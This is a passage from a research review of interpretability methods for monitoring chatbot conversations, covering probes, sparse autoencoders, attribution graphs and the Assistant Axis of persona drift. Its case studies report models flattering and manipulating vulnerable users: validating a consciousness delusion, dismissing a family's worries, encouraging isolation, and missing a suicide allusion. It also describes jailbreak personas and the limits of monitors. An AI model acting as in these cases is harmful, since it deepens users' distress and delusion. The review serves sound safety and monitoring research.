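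The best layer also depends on the property. Mishra and colleagues' probe for correct answers worked best at layer 29 of Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers. The exact choice may matter less than this suggests, since a median of eight layers performed about as well as the best single layer in their study.

The more layers researchers try, the more likely it is that one will look good by chance. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) made 480 directions, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers. The researchers picked the best layer for each dataset before further testing, and compared the selected directions with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* chooses the layer separately for each probe and token position, using examples held back for that purpose.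 For a monitor, researchers should fix the layer before they look at the conversations they want to explain, or they may pick one because the curve happens to rise there.

### Choosing the token and the speaker

Karny and colleagues take their reading at the end of the user's message so they can show it before Llama replies. They argue that the token there best captures the model's state as it is about to respond, and that averaging over earlier text would misweight parts of the conversation. They describe this token both as the last one in the user's prompt and as the one immediately before the reply, but these are different positions in Llama's chat format. The difference could matter, because Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion readings at those two positions were weakly correlated.

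Researchers also compute the direction from averages over whole replies but use it to score a single token before the reply exists. *Persona Matters* (2026) computed directions from the prompt average, the reply average and the last prompt token, although its experiments use only the reply average. A monitor that reads the last prompt token could avoid this mismatch by using a direction computed at that token.

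A reading taken at a single token can depend on how a text is written as well as what it says. In the *Neural Transparency* study, shorter system prompts gave more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and the scores were reliable only when the prompt used complete, properly punctuated sentences. If the same holds for users' messages, a score could jump because someone has started typing in a hurry. An average over the whole reply depends less on any one token, but it comes too late to prevent that reply.

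The same direction can also describe different speakers depending on whose turn it is. A model processes a user's text with the same weights it uses to write its own, as Beckmann and Butlin explain in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), so activations exist for both sides of the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude has one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly unrelated set for the other speaker's. A "sad" reading from the first set describes the user during the user's message and the assistant during its reply. A chart therefore needs a separate curve for each speaker, because a single line through every turn would zigzag between a distressed user and a calm assistant even if neither changed.

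### Putting traits on the same scale

The formula for s gives some traits a much wider range of scores than others. To make the traits comparable, Karny and colleagues had Claude write system prompts that pushed each trait as far as possible in both directions. They ran simulated 12-turn conversations under each prompt, in ten random orders, and recorded the highest and lowest score for each trait. They then divided positive scores by the highest and negative scores by the lowest, and capped the result at 1. As an invented example, a raw score of 0.5 stays 0.5 if the trait's highest score was 1.0, but becomes 0.83 if it was 0.6.

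This makes the traits easier to compare but can distort the trend. Once a score reaches the cap, the curve stays flat even if the trait keeps rising. The curve can also bend at zero. If the highest score for a trait was 1.0 and the lowest was −0.25, a raw move from −0.1 to 0 covers 0.4 of the negative scale, while an equal move from 0 to 0.1 covers only 0.1 of the positive scale. The display also labels scores above zero "empathetic" and scores below it "unempathetic", although the recipe doesn't ensure that zero is halfway between the two groups.

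Even on a common scale, trait scores differ widely in how much they change in response to user messages. Karny and colleagues had Claude write messages meant to bring out each trait and measured how far the scores moved. When Llama had an ordinary assistant prompt, its empathy score rose by 0.66 on average after messages aimed at empathy, but its sycophancy score rose by only 0.06 after messages aimed at sycophancy. The small rise could mean either that the messages didn't make Llama much more sycophantic or that the score missed the change. A nearly flat sycophancy curve is therefore weak evidence that the model has stayed honest.

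Another option is to compare each reading with readings from a large collection of conversations. In one experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues express readings as standard deviations from the average over more than 6,000 transcripts, so a value of 2 is unusually high for that trait. But their transcript viewer sets its colours by the strongest readings within each transcript, so the same shade can mean a strong emotion in one conversation and a weak one in another.

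Rescaling doesn't help if what a direction represents changes during the conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. The changes mostly affected information relevant to the conversation, while general knowledge stayed largely in place. Checking a direction with unrelated questions at every turn could therefore miss a reversal in its readings on the subject of the conversation.

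## Reading many features per turn with sparse autoencoders

Directions and probes track traits that a researcher chose in advance. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher can instead see which of thousands of features became more active during a conversation, then decide which matter.

### From an activation to labelled features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder calculates a score for every feature from the activation, then sets all but the highest scores to zero. The decoder stores a direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's score and adds the results together to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both parts to bring the rebuilt activation as close to the original as possible. An invented SAE with three features, which may keep only one of them, shows the calculation:

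```
activation a = (2, 3)

feature    direction     score (a · direction)
1          (1, 0)        2.0
2          (0, 1)        3.0
3          (0.6, 0.8)    3.6   <- kept

rebuilt activation = 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88)
squared error      = (2 − 2.16)² + (3 − 2.88)² = 0.04
```

Feature 3 alone comes close to the original. Keeping feature 2 instead would have given (0, 3), with an error of 4. The encoder and decoder use the same directions here, but a real SAE learns separate weights for each.

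To label the features, Der and colleagues showed Claude the 25 examples that activated each one most strongly and asked for a short description. These labels may describe a feature's weaker activations poorly.

An ordinary SAE repeats the whole process at every token. In an example from Der and colleagues, a ten-turn conversation of only 250 tokens produces 128,000 feature activations, with 128 active features per token at each of four layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of notes on preliminary work, reports thousands to millions of activations even for short transcripts, many of them for features about syntax or particular words.

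### One value per turn

The simplest way to shorten the list is to combine each feature's activations over a turn. Suppose a reply has four tokens and two features of interest:

| Feature | Activation at each token | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "lock" | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Reassuring tone | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |

The sum and the mean both rank the reassuring tone first, while the maximum ranks the single word first. The sum and the mean always produce the same ranking within one turn, but they differ between turns because the sum grows with length. A chart of sums could therefore rise simply because the chatbot's replies were getting longer.

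The maximum is better than the mean at catching brief harmful content. If a feature for dangerous instructions has an activation of 10 at 20 tokens of a 400-token reply and 0 elsewhere, its mean is only 0.5. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) generally got the best results from the maximum when they looked for harmful intent in prompts. Reading only the marker token at the end of the user's message worked about as well. They suspect that the model gathers information about the prompt at that token.

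Der and colleagues wanted to capture broad characteristics such as tone and subject, and found by inspection that the sum captured them far more reliably than the maximum. A monitor could reasonably keep both a mean and a maximum for each feature, since the mean is suited to detecting a gradual change of tone and the maximum to detecting a single dangerous passage.

### Averaging before extracting features

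Turn-averaged SAEs reverse the order, averaging the activations first and extracting features afterwards. If a turn T has |T| tokens with activations x_t, the SAE learns to rebuild their average:

```
x̄    = (1/|T|) Σ x_t                          average over the turn
z    = top scores of W_enc (x̄ − b_dec) + b_enc    active features
x̂    = W_dec z + b_dec                        rebuilt average
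loss = ||x̄ − x̂||²
```

W_enc and W_dec are the weights of the encoder and decoder, and b_enc and b_dec are constants. The only difference from an ordinary SAE is the input.

Averaging removes word-level detail because the differences between words cancel out. Suppose the first number in an activation depends on the tone of a reply and the second depends on the current word. Four tokens might have the activations (2, 5), (2, −5), (2, 3) and (2, −3). Their average is (2, 0), which preserves only the tone. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones.

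The order matters because an ordinary SAE discards all but the strongest features at each token. A faint tone that runs through a reply may not be among the strongest features at any token, in which case summing the features afterwards can't recover it.

An ordinary SAE also reconstructs averages badly. Der and colleagues measured the squared error relative to the squared size of the activations, so an output of all zeros would score 1. The ordinary SAE scored 0.162 on single tokens but 0.355 on averages. The turn-averaged SAE scored 0.097 on averages and 1.799 on single tokens, which is worse than all zeros. The turn-averaged SAE can therefore help describe a reply but is a poor tool for finding the sentence responsible.

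The researchers trained this SAE at layer 19 of Qwen 2.5 7B, using chatbot replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations. One pass through about 1.58 million replies took an hour and a half on four H100 processors. SAEs trained only on chatbot replies reconstructed users' messages 1.5 to 3 times worse than replies, and adding users' messages to the training data largely closed the gap. A monitor that tracks a user's distress would need an SAE trained on users' messages too.

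### Describing a turn and recognising it

Der and colleagues compared the two kinds of SAE on 2,000 new replies. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the labels of a reply's active features and had to pick the right reply from ten candidates. In the other, it received a 24-entry summary of the reply, with entries such as topic, tone and certainty, and chose which of two lists of features described the reply more completely.

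| Features | Picked the right reply | Won comparisons on description |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Token-level, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Token-level, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |

The token-level features did better at recognition because their labels often refer to specific words in the reply. The turn-averaged features gave a fuller description, but their 87.9% win rate is an average over four alternatives. Two of these were versions of a hybrid SAE that learns both kinds of feature, and one of those versions won only 3.4% of its own comparisons. Turn-averaged features won 79.7% of the time against token-level features with the maximum.

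The result also depends on which model is the judge and whether the researchers write the opening of its answer, a common way to control the format. When they did this for Sonnet, the turn-averaged win rate fell to 49.1%, no better than chance. Haiku 4.5, another Claude model, gave 82.7% with this technique and 62.7% without it. Turn-averaged features also scored highest on a measure that compares the meaning of labels and summaries without a judge, but their score was only slightly higher than the sum's (0.663 against 0.647). The summary instructions prohibited quoting or paraphrasing the reply, which probably favours features with general labels.

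Neither test matches what a conversation monitor has to do. The nine wrong candidates in the recognition test were random replies, so most would have been about a different topic. A monitor has to detect the smaller difference between one reply and the next in the same conversation.

### Searching for features of a known trait

Researchers can search the features for a chosen trait. Der and colleagues took replies produced under opposite system prompts, as is done to compute a persona vector, and ranked features by how much more active they were when the trait was present. For malice, the top ten turn-averaged features included one for "Dismissive, invalidating, and toxic responses to people in distress" and another for instructions on killing or harming people. Separate features could show whether a chatbot was insulting a user or giving dangerous instructions, which a malice direction would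 combine in one number. For paranoia, the top feature was about control, simulation and the manipulation of society, themes that also come up in delusional conversations.

The rankings are very noisy. The top turn-averaged feature for making things up had the label "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", which is nearly the opposite of the trait. A feature for jailbroken personas, characters that users invent to get around a model's safety rules, appeared in the top tens for malice, making things up and flattery. If that feature rose during a conversation, a reviewer could not tell from its label alone which of the three was happening.

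### Tracing a 14-turn conversation backwards

Unlike a list of active features, an attribution graph estimates how much earlier messages contributed to each feature. Most nodes represent a single feature at one layer in one turn, and each edge estimates how much one feature affected another at a later layer.

Der and colleagues calculate an edge's weight by working out how much a small push along the earlier feature's direction would change the later feature, averaged over the tokens in both turns. They then multiply this by the earlier feature's activation. If the activation is 4 and a push of 1 would raise the later feature by 0.05, the edge has a weight of 0.2. The calculation assumes that doubling the push doubles the effect, which is only approximately true inside a language model.

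They applied this to a 14-turn conversation in which a chatbot first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive, degenerate text. The conversation came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is older than Qwen 2.5, so another chatbot presumably wrote the replies. The graph shows how Qwen processes the transcript, which may differ from how the original chatbot produced its replies.

With 128 features at each of four layers, 14 turns give 7,168 feature nodes. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. An algorithm then kept the nodes that accounted for 80% of the total influence on the output and the edges that accounted for 98% of the influence between them. About 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges remained, still far too many to read. The researchers therefore started at the degenerate text, followed the strongest edges back by hand and grouped similar features together. They arrived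 at this chain:

```
layer 21   repetitive, looping or degenerate text
              ^
layer 16   attempts to override AI safety rules
              ^
layer 11   nuclear weapons: design, history, construction
              ^
layer 6    AI safety disclaimers
```

The features in the lower layers came from earlier turns. On this reading, the model's representation of the conversation as an attempt to get around its rules contributed strongly to the breakdown. When the researchers repeated this with token-level features, they found none for such attempts, and the path led to features for chemical names and the JSON data format.

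This is a plausible account of one conversation. The researchers chose both the conversation and the path through the graph, and someone else might have followed different edges. They also started from the degenerate text, so the chain explains the final breakdown rather than the change from refusal to compliance, which was more important for harm. To study that change, a researcher would have to start a new graph at the first compliant reply.

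Der and colleagues tested the edges in 300 other conversations of two, four or six turns by adjusting earlier features and measuring how later ones changed. For the 40 strongest edges in each graph, the later feature almost always moved in the predicted direction. The predicted size of the change was less accurate. Its correlation with the measured change was weakest for turn-averaged features and fell as conversations got longer. The 14-turn conversation is more than twice as long as any in this test, so its edge weights could be considerably less accurate.

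A separate experiment traced the influence of a system prompt with 12 paragraphs, one of which told the model to offer a crisis line to anyone in distress. That paragraph's share of the prompt's influence rose from 6.2% for a neutral request to 7.2% when a user wrote about feeling hopeless. The relevant paragraph gained influence in all eight questions the researchers tried, usually by less than one percentage point. Token-level features gave similar increases, so the main benefit of averaging features over each turn in this experiment was a smaller graph.

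### Monitoring a reply as the model writes it

Features can't be averaged over a whole reply until the reply is finished. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) used token-level features to track the topic of a reply as the model wrote it. The study used Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and covered seven business topics, such as healthcare, legal and customer service. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 10,000 prompt-reply pairs, with a topic label for every passage.

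The researchers ran the finished exchanges through Gemma and trained small detectors to identify the topic at each token. They then used the same detectors while Gemma wrote its own replies. This is possible because an activation depends only on the current token and those before it, so a given text produces the same activations whether the model reads or writes it. But the style of the text can change, and Gemma's replies were about 50% longer than those in the training data.

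The choice of features greatly affected how well the detectors worked. Each detector received 150 features from each of ten layers. On the 4-billion-parameter model, one type of detector scored 87.4 out of 100 for accuracy on the prepared replies when it was given the most active features, and it assigned only 69% of tokens in Gemma's own replies to a topic the user had asked about. When it was given the features that differed most between topics, the figures rose to 96.4 and 95%. A chart of a conversation's most active features could therefore leave out the ones that best separate harmful replies from harmless ones.

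Gemma's own replies had no token-by-token labels, so the test can't show whether the detectors picked up a change of topic at the right word. The detectors also had no "none of these" category, and they usually classified the jokes and small talk that the researchers inserted as general news. A harm monitor built the same way would need a category for ordinary conversation. It would also need testing over several turns, since every exchange here had only one prompt and one reply.

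Mallagundla and Patel then trained the same detectors on the raw activations, without an SAE. The detector above was about as accurate without the SAE (96.3%) as with it (96.4%), and another type was two points more accurate without it. The SAE version was smaller, with 2.1 million parameters in the detector and about 3.8 million in the part of the SAE that calculates the chosen features, compared with 20.7 million in the detector without the SAE.

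### Features or a plain probe

Plain probes also did slightly better in several other comparisons. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Its SAE probes applied logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The researchers used validation data to pick the best method for each task, with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes made the overall results slightly worse. Adding them also brought no meaningful gain when there were few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

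These probes read only the last token, which might put SAEs at a disadvantage on longer texts. Kantamneni and Engels report in an online post that taking the maximum or mean over all tokens improved the SAE probes. A probe on raw activations that learned how much to weight each token then removed most of the SAE probes' advantage.

Smith and colleagues studied a task closer to harm monitoring. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on new requests with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. A plain linear probe was nearly perfect. The best single SAE feature did worse, and combining five or more features closed most of the gap. They had expected the SAE features to do better on new data, because they thought a few meaningful features would pick up fewer accidental patterns. The SAE did help them find flaws in their training data, where the harmful and harmless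 requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment tested the wrong use of SAEs. Marks thought that restricting a probe to a few features shows little about whether the features are meaningful, and that a fairer test would let people read the labels and decide which features to keep. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar with a language model instead of people. One of their probes, meant to detect the phrase "living room", included a feature for scientific equipment. Keeping only the feature with the most relevant label raised AUROC on altered text by 0.024 for this probe and by 0.052 for another, so the labels had some practical value.

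The clearest result in favour of SAE probes comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that finds personal data in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents. The researchers could train only on invented messages, and SAE probes generalised better than plain probes to real ones. Harm monitors often face the same problem, since much of their training data comes from simulated users. But names and addresses are easier to define than a worsening delusion. The SAE probes also had no advantage in a test on English text alone, and a small text model trained for the task matched or beat them on the real messages.

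Goodfire also found that activations tend to grow in size as the text gets longer, so a reading from either kind of probe can rise during a conversation even if the property it measures stays the same. Goodfire reduced the effect by splitting messages into pieces of at most 128 tokens. A conversation monitor can't do that without losing the earlier messages that make a question about locks worrying. It could instead compare each reading with readings at the same point in long, harmless conversations.

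When researchers can already define and label a harm, a plain probe or a difference of means is the better first choice, because neither requires training an SAE. An SAE is more useful when they have conversations that led to harmful replies but don't yet know which internal changes came first. They could look for features whose activation rose before those replies, train a plain probe on the most promising pattern, and test it on new conversations.

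## Tracking the model's persona through simulated conversations

Lu and colleagues tracked readings along a single direction, the Assistant Axis, through 3,600 simulated conversations. They varied only the topic of conversation, which makes their study the main controlled evidence on what moves a model away from its usual character.

### Building the axis from 275 roles

The researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 human and non-human roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and hive. Claude wrote five system prompts for each role. The researchers also prepared 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role.

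GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the replies. In full role-play, the model never mentions being an AI. In partial role-play, it still identifies as an AI but takes on some of the role. To capture the ordinary assistant, the researchers asked the same 240 questions once with no system prompt and once under each of four neutral prompts, such as "Respond as yourself". They averaged the activations for each role, then took a difference of means, as for a single trait:

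```
axis = average for the default assistant − average over the fully played roles
```

Both sides of the subtraction answer the same questions, so differences in topic should largely cancel out.

The subtraction guarantees that the default assistant scores higher than the average role, so the axis alone doesn't show that models treat the assistant as special. Better evidence came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The researchers applied it to the role averages, leaving out the default assistant. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to professional ones. When the default assistant was then placed on this direction, it was 3% of the way in from the professional extreme. On the next nine directions, it was 27 to 50% of the way in from the nearer extreme.

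Roles near the assistant end of the axis include evaluator, reviewer, consultant and analyst, while those near the far end include ghost, hermit, bard and trickster. For Qwen, traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" go with the assistant end, and traits such as "enigmatic" and "dramatic" go with the far end. A low reading therefore means that a reply resembles those of theatrical characters, not that it is dangerous, and part of the resemblance may be prose style.

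The leading direction also depends on which roles researchers choose. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) used social roles at five levels, from small-scale to large-scale. The leading direction followed scale, and the default assistants were near the third level in a Qwen model and the fourth in a Llama model. Lu and colleagues found that even with their own roles, the leading direction in Llama 3.1 70B did not clearly separate assistant-like characters from the rest. They therefore recommend the subtraction, which measures distance from the assistant regardless of how else the roles differ.

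### Readings in four kinds of conversation

Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B played the assistant, with no system prompt. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. The researchers invented five people for each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations. Kimi K2 then gave each person 20 topics. For example, a student in the coding set is stuck on a physics simulation, and a magazine editor in the writing set is trimming a feature before a deadline. A graduate student in the therapy-like set wants to know why minor feedback from an adviser is paralysing, and a media artist in the philosophical set speculates about how AI systems might classify the world. Each pairing of assistant and simulated user had 100 conversations per subject, each with up to 15 turns.

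Coding and writing conversations generally stayed near the assistant end, with slight drift, while therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved well away from it. This held for all three assistants, whichever model played the user, although Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices. Llama drifted most in philosophical conversations and least in writing ones. Lu and colleagues show the size of these movements only as curves, without giving numbers.

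Repeating the measurement with the leading direction from the principal component analysis again gave low readings for therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Some of the curves fell as the conversation went on, but others started low. For those that started low, monitoring the level would have revealed the unusual state from the beginning, while monitoring the trend would have revealed little.

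### Messages that go with drift

To find out which kinds of user messages shift the model's position on the axis, the researchers grouped the messages by meaning and measured where the model's next reply fell.

| Next reply near the assistant end | Next reply far from it |
|---|---|
| A limited task, such as writing a checklist | Pressing the model to reflect on itself and stop hedging |
| A technical question | Demanding to know what its experience is like |
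| Editing or refining a text | Asking for a particular authorial voice |
| A practical how-to question | Disclosing something emotionally painful |

Only some of the messages in the right-hand column suggest any risk. In others, one user asks for a text to sound rougher and more ironic, and another describes going to a pottery class with badly shaking hands. A monitor that raised an alarm at every low reading would flag novelists and people who just want to talk about a bad month, along with users who need help.

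The researchers conclude that each reading depends more on what the user has just written than on the previous reading. As an earlier section described, the meaning of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reading. It accounted for only 10% of the variation in how far the reading had moved since the previous reply. On the researchers' view, a falling curve can mean that the user's messages have become more personal or philosophical, and the model may have no tendency to keep drifting by itself.

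The two percentages don't settle this, however. If every reply in the coding conversations had a reading of 5 and every reply in the therapy-like ones had a reading of 2, a message about debugging would predict a 5 and a message about grief would predict a 2, without error, even though no reading changed within a conversation. The analysis pooled all four subjects, so some of the 53 to 77% must come from steady differences between subjects. The change since the last reply also depends on the previous message, which the prediction left out. A better test would predict each reading from both the latest message and the previous reading, within a single subject.

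### Three conversations that went wrong

The averages don't show what a low reading looks like, so Lu and colleagues also describe individual conversations in which a person or a language model played the kind of user who might draw out a worrying reply. The researchers judged for themselves which replies were harmful and give no scoring rule for these cases.

**A delusion about AI consciousness.** A user asked Qwen whether it was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, writing that it wasn't aware in the way the user was but that it did more than match patterns. The reading fell as the user kept rejecting the hedges and claimed to feel that something else was happening.

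Later, the user mentioned that relatives were worried. The reading was now far from the assistant end, and Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality and were close to something real. This is the first plainly harmful reply the researchers describe. When the user raised the family's concern again, Qwen said that a relative couldn't see what the user saw, and praised the user as a pioneer. The reading stayed low throughout this part of the conversation.

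The reading began to fall before Qwen dismissed the family's concern, so an alarm based on it could have come in time. There were also warning signs in the text alone: the user was pressing a claim about hidden awareness, and then reported that people close to them were alarmed.

**Withdrawal from other people.** In another conversation with Qwen, the user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen promised always to listen without judging, which most reviewers would probably accept from a chatbot. The user then proposed drastic changes, including living off-grid, and Qwen offered to go along with this if it was what the user's heart wanted. Finally, the user said they would never speak to anyone else, and Qwen promised to stay forever and never ask them to change that decision. It also missed a possible allusion to suicide.

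The reading drifted down slowly over the conversation, and the replies got worse just as gradually. The researchers call the encouragement to withdraw clearly harmful, but they don't say at which turn the replies became harmful, so we can't tell from this case how much warning the reading gave.

**Suicidal thoughts.** The Llama conversation from the first section went through a similar middle stage. Llama first said its purpose was to give assistance and information. As the simulated user became more attached, Llama claimed never to have interacted with anyone like them and, according to Anthropic's summary, gradually took the place of a romantic companion. The reading fell slowly over these turns. The user said they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else, then wrote about leaving the world behind. Llama presented this as an escape from pain and didn't recognise an emergency.

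Before the user alluded to suicide, Llama had falsely claimed a special relationship and the user had given up on other people. Either could have justified an earlier alarm. The reading adds a signal from inside the model, but to be useful in a conversation like this one, it would have to be more reliable than a monitor that only reads the text, or give an earlier warning.

The researchers chose all three cases to illustrate drift, so the cases can't show how often drift ends in harm. The 3,600 conversations would be better evidence, because they weren't selected for bad outcomes and many readings still fell, but Lu and colleagues don't report how many of them contained a harmful reply. When they replayed the three cases while keeping the activations from moving far from the assistant end, the replies improved, which suggests that drift contributed to the harm.

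### An angel and a demon at the same distance

Even a perfectly measured distance from the assistant doesn't reveal what character the model has moved towards. An invented example with two roles and activations of two numbers shows why:

```
              activation     reading
assistant      (4,  0)          4
angel          (1,  3)          1
demon          (1, −3)          1
```

The average of the two roles is (1, 0). Subtracting it from the assistant's activation gives (3, 0), so a reading along this axis depends only on the first number. The angel and the demon have the same reading, even though their second numbers differ greatly.

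Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play a role, then asked it a harmful question in the next turn. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but Qwen gave harmful answers more often as the demon. Replies that started near the assistant end of the scale were very rarely harmful. In this test, a high reading, near the assistant end, was therefore more informative than a low one about whether the reply would be harmful. The researchers interpret this to mean that leaving the assistant persona makes harmful characters possible but not certain.

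*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) gives a geometric reason to distinguish between the two. It compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The Assistant Axis had a similarity of −0.12 to the direction for refusing requests in a Llama model and −0.06 in a Qwen model. Its similarity to the direction for a compliant persona was 0.10 and 0.13, respectively. A model's activations could therefore move a long way along either direction with little effect on the Assistant Axis reading.

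A monitor for harm might do better with an axis that contrasts harmful roles with harmless ones. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) built such axes for deception and sycophancy. The default assistant lay near the harmless characters on both. The axes had some success at classifying five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets without training on them. Movement towards the harmful roles on an axis for one kind of harm would at least show which kind was developing. A single axis for harmful behaviour in general helped probes trained on either deception or sycophancy detect the other, but a reading on it wouldn't show which of the two was happening.

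### Averaged curves and simulated users

Each point on the drift curves is an average over many conversations. If the average falls by 1, every conversation may have fallen by 1, or a fifth of them may have fallen by 5 while the rest did not change. The second possibility matters more for safety, because some users would be talking to a very different character. A monitor also has to work on single conversations, whose curves are likely to be much more jagged than the average.

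The average can fall even when no conversation changes. Suppose 50 conversations hold steady at 4 and another 50 at 2, for an average of 3. If 40 of the conversations at 4 end early, perhaps because the user's problem is solved, the average of the remaining 60 is about 2.3. Lu and colleagues average each turn over the conversations that reached it and leave out turns reached by fewer than ten, so the last points on a curve may represent a small and unusual group. Curves drawn only from conversations that lasted all 15 turns would show whether early endings affected the average.

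The instructions to the simulated users may also have increased the drift. The model playing the user was told to act like a human seeking help, but also that the purpose was to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in the other model. With that goal, it may press harder on questions about consciousness than most people would. The same instructions applied to coding and writing, where readings stayed fairly steady, so they can't explain the whole difference between subjects. But they may have had more effect in conversations about the nature of AI, which offer more openings for odd behaviour than conversations about debugging.

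The instructions also limited most messages to two sentences and discouraged pleasantries. A person in distress may write several paragraphs, apologise, repeat themselves or go silent for a day. The researchers had people check that the transcripts seemed natural. This would catch clumsy dialogue, but it can't show that distressed users write like the simulated ones.

Simulated users can also drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which studies models playing assigned characters, cites earlier work that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the model's attention to its original instructions weakens as the conversation grows. A simulated student with perfectionism could therefore be a different sort of user by turn 15, which might shift the assistant's reading. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*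 (2026) connects persona drift with the states that two models tend to settle into when they talk without a human. Using three different models as users reduces the influence of any one model's tendencies, but all three are still language models. Lu and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with people.

### The axis in other languages and models

Other researchers have reproduced the axis more thoroughly than the drift. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt it in Qwen 3 32B with only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs. The direction is evidently easy to recover in this model, even without the full list of 275 roles.

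They then translated the prompts and questions into 30 other languages and built an axis in each. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation explains little of the gap. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less similar to the English one, although Chinese, at 0.621, was an exception. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the translations and no human checked them, so poor wording could account for some of the difference.

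For a monitor, the position of ordinary replies matters more than the angle between axes. Yoo and colleagues compared Qwen's default replies in 31 languages with a threshold calibrated on English. Before any conversation had begun, the average default reply was already below the threshold in every language except English. A monitor using that threshold would classify an ordinary answer in Swahili as drift. If a user switched from English to Swahili mid-conversation, the reading might also fall suddenly without any change in the model's behaviour. Each language would need its own baseline, and probably its own axis.

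These measurements used replies to single questions, so they don't test whether therapy-like conversations cause drift in other languages. *ContextEcho* (2026) follows long sessions with 23 models from 10 organisations, but it judges persona from the models' behaviour rather than their activations. It also complicates the finding that coding keeps a model in character, because several models drifted substantially in long sessions as coding agents, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Some changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Shortening the accumulated context didn't reliably undo the drift, but a single reminder of the intended character largely did.

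Lu and colleagues' coding conversations lasted at most 15 turns, while *ContextEcho* examined sessions of up to 1,500 steps. Both results can be correct if coding questions keep a model near its assistant persona for a while but very long sessions weaken that persona. To test this, researchers would have to measure the model's position on the Assistant Axis throughout sessions of that length.

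## Tracking distress: the user's and the model's

Therapy-like conversations caused all three models that Lu and colleagues tested to drift from their usual character. A low reading on the Assistant Axis indicates this drift, but it doesn't show whether the user was in distress. A monitor needs a separate measure of the user's distress that distinguishes it from any emotion-like state of the model.

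### Features for suicide, sadness and paranoia

In 2024, *pSAE-chiatry* searched Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, for SAE features related to psychiatric crises. Across the model's layers, the author found 29 features related to suicide and 42 related to sadness, but none related to mania or paranoia. One suicide feature responded more strongly to prompts about suicide than to prompts about homicide, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting death or violence. Strengthening a suicide feature also changed what the model wrote.

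A monitor limited to these features would have been little use for the man who thinks his neighbour is making the hum. It might have picked up his sadness, but it had no feature to track his growing suspicion, and a reviewer could have mistaken the flat chart for a good sign. Gemma may still have represented paranoia, because an SAE can split a rare theme among several features or merge it into a broader one, and a search can miss a feature with an unhelpful label. Der and colleagues later found a feature for related themes in the larger Qwen 2.5 7B.

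Even a feature that looks right may have an uncertain meaning. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features, lists one for Llama 3.1 8B that is active on about one token in 1,100. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled it "suicide and death", while GPT-5 labelled it as language about self-harm or suicide, especially first-person intent. If Gemini's label is right, an obituary could activate the feature as strongly as a message from someone in danger.

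Some causes of distress may also be much harder to detect than others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) examined two suicide-detection classifiers based on ALBERT, a small language model. They trained one on Reddit posts by people whose suicide risk had been rated, and the other on 30% of those posts plus posts that ChatGPT wrote to cover neglected risk factors. For each classifier, they averaged the SAE features over posts about one risk factor and over unrelated Reddit posts, then measured the cosine distance between the two averages. A distance of 0 means that the averages point in the same direction.

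| Risk factor | Trained on Reddit posts only | Trained with added ChatGPT posts |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Financial crisis | 0.213 | 0.524 |
| Anxiety | 0.049 | 0.268 |
| Bullying | 0.019 | 0.206 |
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |

The first classifier could barely distinguish posts about bullying from ordinary posts. A distress reading with the same weakness could rise sharply for a user who has lost a job but hardly move for a bullied teenager.

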